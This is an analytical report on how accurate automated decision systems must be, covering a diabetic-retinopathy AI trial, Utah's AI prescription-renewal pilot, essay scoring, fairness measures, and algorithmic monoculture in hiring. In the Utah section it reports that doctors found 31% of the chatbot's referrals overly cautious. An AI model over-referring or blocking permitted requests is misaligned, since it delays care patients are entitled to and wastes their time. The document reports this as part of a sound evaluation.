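IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. It analyses photographs of the retina taken in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist. No doctor has to look at the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine.

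The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). Ten clinics enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the AI's result. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. An outside firm held the software so that IDx couldn't alter it during the trial.

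Both the software and the readers produced a usable result for 819 people.

| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The raw sensitivity is 87.4% and the raw specificity is 89.5%. The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. The model adjusts the specificity because the trial deliberately recruited extra people with high blood sugar.

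### Why a lower limit of 81.8% was a pass

The trial's goals were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The results exceeded both, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been below the goal.

| | Null hypothesis | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
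| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The system passed because the whole interval for its sensitivity lay above 75%, and its specificity met the equivalent requirement. The trial had set out to reject the null hypothesis, which was that sensitivity was no better than 75%. The interval did not have to lie above the 85% goal. The goals were the alternative hypotheses, the performance levels that the designers used to calculate how many patients they needed.

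The trial therefore gave good evidence that the system finds more than 75% of cases, but didn't establish that it finds 85%. For the whole interval to be above 85%, the system would have had to find about 179 of the 198 people with the disease, instead of 173. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's "required accuracy" means 75% or 85%, because a system that finds exactly 75% of cases misses 25 in every 100, compared with 15 for one that finds exactly 85%.

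There were good reasons to accept a fairly low bar. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so for many patients the alternative was no test. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Most of the cases the system missed were less serious. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when cases identified by a second imaging method were included.

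The readers could not finish grading 40 people, and if the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The AI rejected another 33 people's photographs as too poor to judge, and 10 of those people had the disease. A clinic has to refer patients whose photographs are rejected, because treating a rejection as a negative result would have missed those 10 cases.

The bar also covered only one condition. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. An ophthalmologist might have noticed, so a clinic that replaces eye examinations with this test loses a chance to find other conditions, which the sensitivity figure does not measure.

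### The same test in other clinics

The trial's base rate was high, and the extra recruitment had raised it. Abràmoff and colleagues report it as 23.8%, although 198 out of 819 is 24.2%. Among the 500 people who joined without that recruitment, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. Applying Bayes' rule to the published sensitivity and specificity gives these results for 1,000 patients.

| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Predictive value |
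|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.2% (whole trial) | 211 | 70 | 31 | 75% |
| 19.4% (without extra recruitment) | 169 | 75 | 25 | 69% |
| 5% | 44 | 88 | 6 | 33% |

In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, two out of three flags would be wrong. That is tolerable here because a specialist examines everyone the system flags before any treatment.

Measured accuracy can also fall when a system moves from the laboratory to the clinic. An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points higher than in the trial. In the laboratory, the experts who supplied the correct answers saw only the images that the software saw. In the trial, they had better photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, so they could find disease that the software's images did not show. A developer who tests a system only against people with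 the same limited information will overestimate its accuracy.

The FDA has since cleared other autonomous systems for the same condition, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. A trial of one system is weak evidence of another's accuracy. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven retinopathy systems on photographs from US veterans and found large differences in how many cases they caught. Most did no better than human graders.

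### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, the telehealth company Doctronic launched an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. State officials had waived some licensing rules for the trial. The chatbot checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or pill bottle, and pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and new symptoms, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the request to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

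Most of the adverse decisions discussed so far harmed the people they were about. Here a wrongful favourable decision is more dangerous, because a patient may keep taking a drug they should have stopped.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

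| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, but the agreement's figure is 250 patients across all drugs. The approved list has about 190 drugs in at least nine classes, so a count by class would have required at least 2,250 reviewed decisions. Under the agreement, 250 patients who each renewed one drug would provide about 1.3 cases per drug on average.

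The agreement also sets no numerical condition for moving from one phase to the next. It names benchmarks for phase one, including how often the AI approves requests and how often doctors agree with it, but gives no values for them. A high approval rate isn't evidence of safety, since a program that approved every request would score 100%. The state can cancel the pilot at any time and for any reason, but this power isn't tied to any particular result that officials or patients could look for.

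Utah set numerical thresholds for a later pilot, in which Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Unlike Doctronic's approach, these thresholds make it possible for the system to fail, but neither approach is based on a stated judgement of how much harm each kind of error does.

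Doctronic's evidence before launch was thin. In its proposal, the company cited a comparison with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that someone should stop taking a drug they have used for years. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that evidence for such systems often came from simulations or the companies' own papers.

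### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

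A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This count is lenient because the second doctor did not review the renewals that the first had approved. Suppose the second doctor had reviewed every case and also questioned 9%. Both doctors would have questioned 3% of the renewals, and each alone another 6%. At least one doctor would still have approved 97%, but both would have approved only 85%.

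Neither article gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The pilot was still in the phase that covers the first 250 patients, so the results presumably come from at most 250 people, though one patient can renew several drugs. The 91% is well below Legion's 98%, and the more generous 97% is also below it.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the doctor could easily make the same mistake, and it would count as agreement. The state has since begun an independent review, which would be more useful if its doctors could see the patient's full medical record.

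The disagreements seem to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic had rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

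### The dispute over suspending the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The members had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an unsuitable treatment for years.

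The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already as safe as ordinary care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It also notes that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory.

This answers the worry about phase one but not about what follows. The pilot is meant to find out whether the review can end, and the state promised only that the company must show "consistent safety" first. The American College of Physicians objected to that next step, approving renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

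Part of the medical objection would remain even if the system were perfectly accurate. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) observes that doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a visit, where they can check for other problems. A system could decide every renewal correctly and still leave some of those problems undiscovered. Doctronic's agreement limits how often patients can renew without seeing a clinician, which should reduce this harm.

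The two sides also disagree about what the AI should be compared with. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to make Doctronic obtain each patient's health record, which may contain test results and diagnoses that pharmacy data lack. It decided that the company should encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, but need not require either. It argued mainly that other ways of renewing a prescription are no better. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records, and busy clinics approve many renewals with little individual review.

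The comparison is fair but limited. The memo acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in the long-term conditions Doctronic handles. The memo also relies on the approved list excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring, but a few pages later it proposes recent lab tests for people taking blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. It also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The critics had evidently found real weaknesses that an overall agreement rate would not have revealed.

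In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the state had set up a working group with the board. The agreement ran for 12 months from signing and allowed one extension of up to a year, so the pilot needed the extension to continue past October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

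### What 250 reviewed cases can show

Suppose the doctors in phase one had found no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 250 cases, this chance falls to 5% when p is 1.2%. If the state finds no errors, it can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, or 12 errors in every 1,000 renewals. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

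| Cases reviewed without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the kind of error. It would be excellent for unnecessary referrals but terrible for fatal drug interactions. If one renewal in 500 were seriously dangerous, 250 reviews would have a 61% chance of including none of them. Over the 1,250 reviews in the first two phases, that chance would fall to 8%, but in phase two the patient may already have the drug when the doctor finds the mistake.

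The first row matters because some drugs are much riskier than others. If only 10 of the 250 patients took a blood thinner and the AI handled all 10 correctly, it could still get a quarter of such patients wrong. The eye trial has the same limitation. IDx-DR flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but a system that missed one such patient in six would still flag all 16 about 5% of the time.

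Legion's first stage requires agreement above 98% on 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. A system with exactly four could have a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. A system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing this stage by luck, and one with a true rate of only 1% has an 11% chance of failing. The second stage gives a much more precise estimate of the true rate. It allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, and a system with exactly nine could have a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

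All these calculations assume the reviewer recognises every error. If doctors notice only half of them, finding no errors in 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of 2.4%. The calculations also assume the system stays the same. IDx-DR's software was locked for its trial, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. A version that approves more requests may make errors that the reviewed version avoided, so the state would need to test it again.

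Phase three is even less likely to catch rare mistakes. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous. If doctors review a random 5%, they have a 90% chance of seeing neither in a given month, and would take 10 months on average to find the first. Their time would be better spent reviewing more blood-thinner renewals and fewer for hay fever tablets.

### Essay scoring

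An essay has no hidden diagnosis that could settle whether a mark is right, so testing organisations compare the machine's marks with those of human markers. The usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and allows for agreement by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

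Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 when two sets of marks are identical and 0 when they agree no better than randomly paired marks would. Suppose a person and a machine mark essays from 1 to 6, with the same average and a standard deviation of one mark each. Randomly paired marks would then have an average squared difference of 2. If the two give the same mark to 60% of essays, differ by one mark on 38% and differ by two marks on 2%, their average squared difference is 0.46 and kappa is 1 − 0.46/2 = 0.77.

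Criteria for automated scoring commonly set a minimum kappa between the machine and a human marker, and limit how far that kappa may fall below the kappa between two human markers. Suppose a testing company sets the minimum at .70 and the limit at .10. If two people reach .85 with each other, a machine that reaches .74 with a person meets the minimum but falls too far below the human kappa. If the two people reach only .72, a machine at .66 is within the limit but fails the minimum. The minimum is needed because the limit alone would be easy to meet when human marking is poor.

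Even .70 permits a lot of disagreement. In the example, a machine could reach it while matching the person's mark on only 46% of essays, differing by one mark on 52% and by two marks on 2%. If those differences are equally likely in either direction at every mark, the machine would fail 27% of candidates to whom the person gives exactly the pass mark. A university that uses the score as one part of an application may accept that, but the score would be a weak basis for refusing someone a qualification.

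Utah officials also use a relative standard. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. For a yes-or-no decision, weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa, which can be calculated from the pilot's first results. The doctors and the AI agreed on about 85% of all requests, if a request for more information counts as disagreement and an overly cautious referral counts as a case that the doctor would have renewed. They would have agreed on 61% by chance, so kappa is about .61. A program that recommended every renewal would have matched the doctors 74% of the time.

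This doesn't make Doctronic's system unsafe, since many of the disagreements were unnecessary referrals, which waste patients' time but don't harm their health. But how good the system looks depends heavily on the measure, since 97%, 91%, 85% and .61 all describe the same few months.

Organisations differ in how much scoring they leave to software. For the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, the Educational Testing Service has paired its software with a human marker and brought in a second person when the two marks were too far apart. This resembles the tie-breaking design that Berger and colleagues tested. Texas leaves more to software in its state school tests. Since 2024, software has scored most written answers, and people have rescored only some of them.

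Average agreement can also be high when an error always affects the same candidates. If the machine in the example matched the human marker except that it took one mark off every essay by a particular tenth of the candidates, its kappa would still be about .95.

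## Errors that fall repeatedly on the same people

As with the essay marks, a good average can hide mistakes that fall mainly on one group, or on the same individuals wherever they apply. This can happen even if the system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

### One score, two error rates

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Its system gives every applicant either a 10% or a 50% probability of default, and these probabilities are correct for both groups. The lender lends to everyone at 10% and refuses everyone at 50%.

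| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Refused | 500 | 250 |
| Share of refused people who would have defaulted (predictive value) | 50% | 50% |
| Share of good borrowers wrongly refused | 250 of 700 (36%) | 125 of 800 (16%) |
| Share of defaulters wrongly accepted | 50 of 300 (17%) | 75 of 200 (38%) |

A refusal is equally good evidence of default in both groups, but a good borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in the other group. This is because more of group A is in the 50% category, where half would have repaid.

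The lender could bring group A's rate of wrongful refusals down to 16% by lending to 281 of the group's 500 riskier applicants. But it would still refuse everyone in group B with the same risk, and it would then accept 64% of group A's defaulters.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this conflict:

share of people without the condition who are flagged = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value] × sensitivity

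If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value, they can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three requirements: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score of people with the predicted trait is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people without it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true.

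The result also applies to human decision-makers, so nobody can reasonably require an AI system to treat groups equally by every measure. An organisation has to say which measure it will be judged on.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about these measures concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) examined the score for the news organisation ProPublica, using data on defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The table combines their results with the base rates that Chouldechova calculated from the same data.

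| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score's predictive value was about the same for both groups, as the last row shows. Other researchers defended the score as calibrated.

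Both sides' figures were compatible. Putting the other three rows into Chouldechova's formula gives wrongful flag rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica found. Even if the predictive value and sensitivity had been identical for the two groups, the rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Chouldechova also found a large gap at the stricter cut-off preferred by critics who thought ProPublica had set the one for "higher risk" too low.

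*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The predictive values were therefore too high, but the error rates that ProPublica had emphasised hardly changed. A more serious problem is that such data count a new arrest as reoffending. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate that group's offending.

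*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing the measure to suit the decision. Equal rates of missed cases across groups may matter most for a test that only leads to a second look, calibration for a score that a doctor interprets, and equal rates of wrongful flags (false positives) for a decision to detain someone. By that reasoning, equal false positive rates may also matter most when a system refuses benefits unaided. But *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and in the lending example, equalising them meant treating people with the same risk differently.

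Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, propose that where the law sets no priority, a system should count as fair enough if its developers made the trade-offs deliberately and with good reasons. This is sensible for unavoidable trade-offs, but many disparities can be avoided. Bambauer and Zarsky describe a medical algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients had more often gone without treatment, for financial and other reasons, so the algorithm rated them healthier than equally ill white patients. A better measure of illness could have made the algorithm more accurate and less biased. An organisation should check that no such improvement is available before it cites the impossibility result.

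### Validity and diversity in hiring

Personnel psychologists have faced a similar conflict for decades. In the United States, white applicants score much higher on average than Black applicants on some tests that predict job performance, so an employer that relies on these tests hires fewer Black applicants. Sackett and colleagues list the differences, in standard deviations, beside each method's validity. The last column below converts each difference into a pass rate, assuming scores follow normal curves with the same spread in both groups.

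| Method | Validity | Black–white difference | Black applicants who pass if 50% of white applicants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | .31 | 0.79 | 21% |
| Work sample | .33 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | .38 | 0.33 | 37% |
| Structured interview | .42 | 0.23 | 41% |
| Integrity test | .31 | 0.10 | 46% |

A gap in pass rates doesn't by itself show how many rejections are wrong. If a given score predicts the same performance whoever earns it, and the test has a validity of .31, a gap of 0.79 between two groups' test scores corresponds to a gap of only about 0.24 in their performance (0.31 × 0.79).

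If half of white applicants are suitable and half pass, the cognitive ability test rejects 40% of suitable white applicants and about 70% of suitable Black applicants. Among those who pass, 60% of white and 57% of Black applicants are suitable, so an employer that checked only the people it hired would see little difference between the groups. The structured interview rejects 36% of suitable white applicants and 45% of suitable Black applicants.

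On revised estimates, avoiding this harm worsens employers' predictions much less than they used to believe. Removing the cognitive ability test from a composite of six predictors lowers its validity from .61 to .56, compared with a fall from .66 to .46 on the older estimates. If half of all applicants are suitable and employers hire half, correct decisions fall from about 71% to 69%, rather than from about 73% to 65%. Sackett and colleagues also found that, for a given number of predictors, combinations with and without the ability test had almost the same average validity.

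An employer can no longer assume that accurate selection requires a large difference in pass rates between groups, although the trade-off still exists and cognitive ability still strongly predicts how well people learn in training. A developer of AI screening software should have to show how its predictions change when it removes the inputs on which the groups differ most or gives them less weight.

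### The same mistake at ten employers

Errors can also fall repeatedly on people who have no group in common. Suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same deterministic system, pass mark and information, the chance is 30%.

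Both arrangements produce about 3,000 wrongful rejections in 10,000 decisions, but nearly everyone gets several acceptances in the first, while 300 people receive all the rejections in the second.

This can happen even if the employers use different systems. Suppose one tenth of suitable applicants are each wrongly rejected by every employer 90% of the time, perhaps because of an unusual career history, while the other suitable applicants are rejected 23% of the time. The average rejection rate is still about 30%, but about 35 in 1,000 suitable applicants are rejected by all ten employers.

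When many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes a possible result, called outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In its tests, sharing training data between systems reliably increased homogenisation, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such exclusion is unfair even when overall accuracy is high.

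Employers can also be worse off when they all use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can lead to worse hiring overall even when it is more accurate than each employer's own method. Two independent judgements contain more information than one judgement used twice, so each of two employers may gain by switching to the algorithm, yet both may be worse off if they both switch.

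### What happened to real applicants

The best evidence from actual hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained models to identify applicants who played like the client's existing staff in the same role. On average, 42% of applications received a negative recommendation, which the researchers treat as a rejection because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

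Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all of them. If every decision had been independent and every position had rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The researchers' baseline, which allows for rejection rates that differ between positions, was also below 4%. Very few people applied to different employers that used the same model, but a person's results from the games stayed on file for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

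When 495 models scored a random sample of applicants, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people apply for a limited range of jobs. In a simulation of wider but still realistic searches, applicants needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were wrong, rather than correct rejections of people unsuited to every job they applied for.

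The same records show how averaging across positions can hide differences between groups. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%. But in about 11% of the positions analysed, the rate for Black applicants was less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, and the gap was statistically significant. About a quarter of applications from Black candidates went to those positions. A vendor that pools all its clients' results in one audit could miss all of these gaps.

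### Whether different language models make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that using different language models reduces monoculture among employers less than one would expect. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

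Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 employers picked one of 20 models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' choices had been independent. Some of these applicants were probably poor candidates, so the 20% is not an error rate.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to call back. They compared each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. Post-training raised the share of candidates who were systemically excluded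 from 5.6% to 17.3%. The share would have been about 1% if each model's preference had been a coin toss.

Most of the increase seems to have a good cause, since post-trained models gave more weight to qualifications and so agreed more often about which candidates were better. But when the researchers varied the candidates' graduation dates without changing their qualifications, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training had made eight of the ten models less favourable to older people. The models had 14 to 35 billion parameters, so larger commercial systems may behave differently.

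### Should AI have to beat people by a margin?

If a shared system's errors fall repeatedly on the same people, matching average human accuracy may not be enough. How much more accurate the system should be depends on how much worse it is to reject one person ten times than to spread ten rejections among several people.

In the example of ten employers, independent recruiters impose an average of three wrongful rejections on each suitable applicant. A shared system with an error rate of e imposes 10 × e on average. If being rejected everywhere does extra harm equal to k more rejections, the system does no more harm than the recruiters when:

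e ≤ 3 / (10 + k)

| Extra harm of rejection by all ten, counted in rejections | Highest acceptable error rate for the shared system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 10% |

The case for a margin is therefore real, but several replies reduce it.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If two employers rank three candidates identically, the first hires the best and the second hires the runner-up, so rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all. The same number of people end up without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. This argument is strong where employers work down a list until they fill their vacancies. It doesn't apply when every employer's filter rejects the same person for missing a pass mark while vacancies remain, or to benefits and fraud checks,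 where refusing one honest claimant doesn't free a place for another.

Some applicants may gain from a shared system. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, people who were hired got employers they liked better when all employers used one model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Under the shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one doubled a person's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. A shared system therefore gives people who have time to apply everywhere less of an advantage than random hiring does.

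Human errors are correlated too. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so the same person can be underrated at one interview after another. If recruiters' errors overlapped so much that all ten rejected the same 10% of suitable applicants, the shared system's limit would rise from 15% to 20%, given an extra harm of 10. Evidence on how much human errors overlap is limited. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections by different companies were close to independent. But the researchers had made the applications about equally appealing, which removed much of what employers might have agreed on, and some companies may have used software to screen them.

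A shared system should also be easier to check and correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect when every outcome depends on one ranking, and that one repair can then fix the system for every employer, whereas thousands of recruiters would each need retraining. This helps only if someone runs the right check. The pymetrics models looked acceptable in the pooled figures, and Michigan's software applied the same faulty rules to everyone for almost two years.

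Waiting for a margin also harms people. If recruiters wrongly reject 30% of suitable applicants and a system would reject 25%, every 100,000 applications from suitable people during the delay lead to 5,000 avoidable rejections. That is a good argument against waiting if only one employer uses the system. If all ten employers adopt it, the table supports waiting only if being rejected by all ten is worse than two extra rejections, which it probably is for someone who needs a job. Delay is harder to justify in medicine, where the alternative may be no test at all.

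A margin also doesn't stop errors from falling repeatedly on the same people. A shared system with an error rate of 10% would still cause all ten employers to reject the same 100 of the 1,000 suitable applicants. Combining several algorithms into one made hiring more accurate in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, but every employer using the combined system would still make the same mistakes about the same people. Giving rejected applicants a different kind of assessment would help more. If each of the ten employers did this, and the second assessments were independent and wrongly rejected 30% of suitable people, fewer than two in a million suitable applicants would be rejected everywhere. However, the employers would pay for more assessments and accept more unsuitable people.

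Creel prefers the cheaper option of having employers add some randomness to their screening. This also gives people just below the pass mark a chance, and lets employers learn how some of the applicants they would normally reject perform. Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the best objection to monoculture, in which many employers share one system, is that it prevents this learning. If an early mistake stops the shared system from recommending a certain kind of applicant, nobody hires such applicants, so employers never get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

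The size of any margin should depend on how many decisions about the same person rely on the same system. A single employer can't find this out from its own records, but vendors that serve many employers can count how often the same people are rejected. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how closely different employers' biases match.

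## Legal requirements and the right to a human decision

The rules in the table call for "appropriate" or "sufficient" accuracy, compare results between groups, or give people a right to have someone review the decision. None specifies how accurate a system must be before it may decide about people unaided.

| Rules | Main requirement | Number | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines (hiring) | Proof of validity if a procedure selects fewer people from one group | Four-fifths, for selection rates only | Still in place, but the main agency plans to rescind them |
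| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A legal ground for deciding unaided, and a person to appeal to | None | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Human oversight and "appropriate" accuracy | None | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK data protection law | Information, a chance to object, and human intervention | None | New version in force since February 2026 |
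| California privacy rules | Notice, and a way to opt out or appeal to a person | None | Users of existing systems must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Explanation, correction of data, and human review | None | Applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

### The four-fifths rule and proof of validity

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against discrimination at work. In 1978, it and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which contain the four-fifths rule. If a race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. They may also act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger one if it is based on only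 a few people.

The pass rates calculated earlier from Sackett and colleagues' figures show how the rule works. When half of white applicants pass a structured interview, 41% of Black applicants do, and this ratio of 82% just meets the rule. At the same white pass rate, the ratios for biodata (74%) and a cognitive ability test (42%) are too low.

Because the rule compares acceptance rates, it is lenient toward filters that reject few people. If a filter accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 92%, which easily satisfies the rule, although the filter rejects members of the second group five times as often.

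An employer has to prove that a test is valid only if the test has an adverse impact. An employer that chose applicants at random would select each group at about the same rate, so it wouldn't have to prove validity. The rule therefore protects groups from unequal results, but an individual can still be rejected because of an inaccurate test.

Once there is adverse impact, the employer can defend the procedure by showing that its scores correlate with job performance. Under the EEOC's Guidelines, the correlation should generally be statistically significant at the .05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong no more than one time in 20. The Guidelines set no minimum size for the correlation. In a study of n employees, the smallest correlation that passes a standard two-sided test is roughly 1.96/√n, so an employer that can study more people can meet the standard with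 a weaker correlation.

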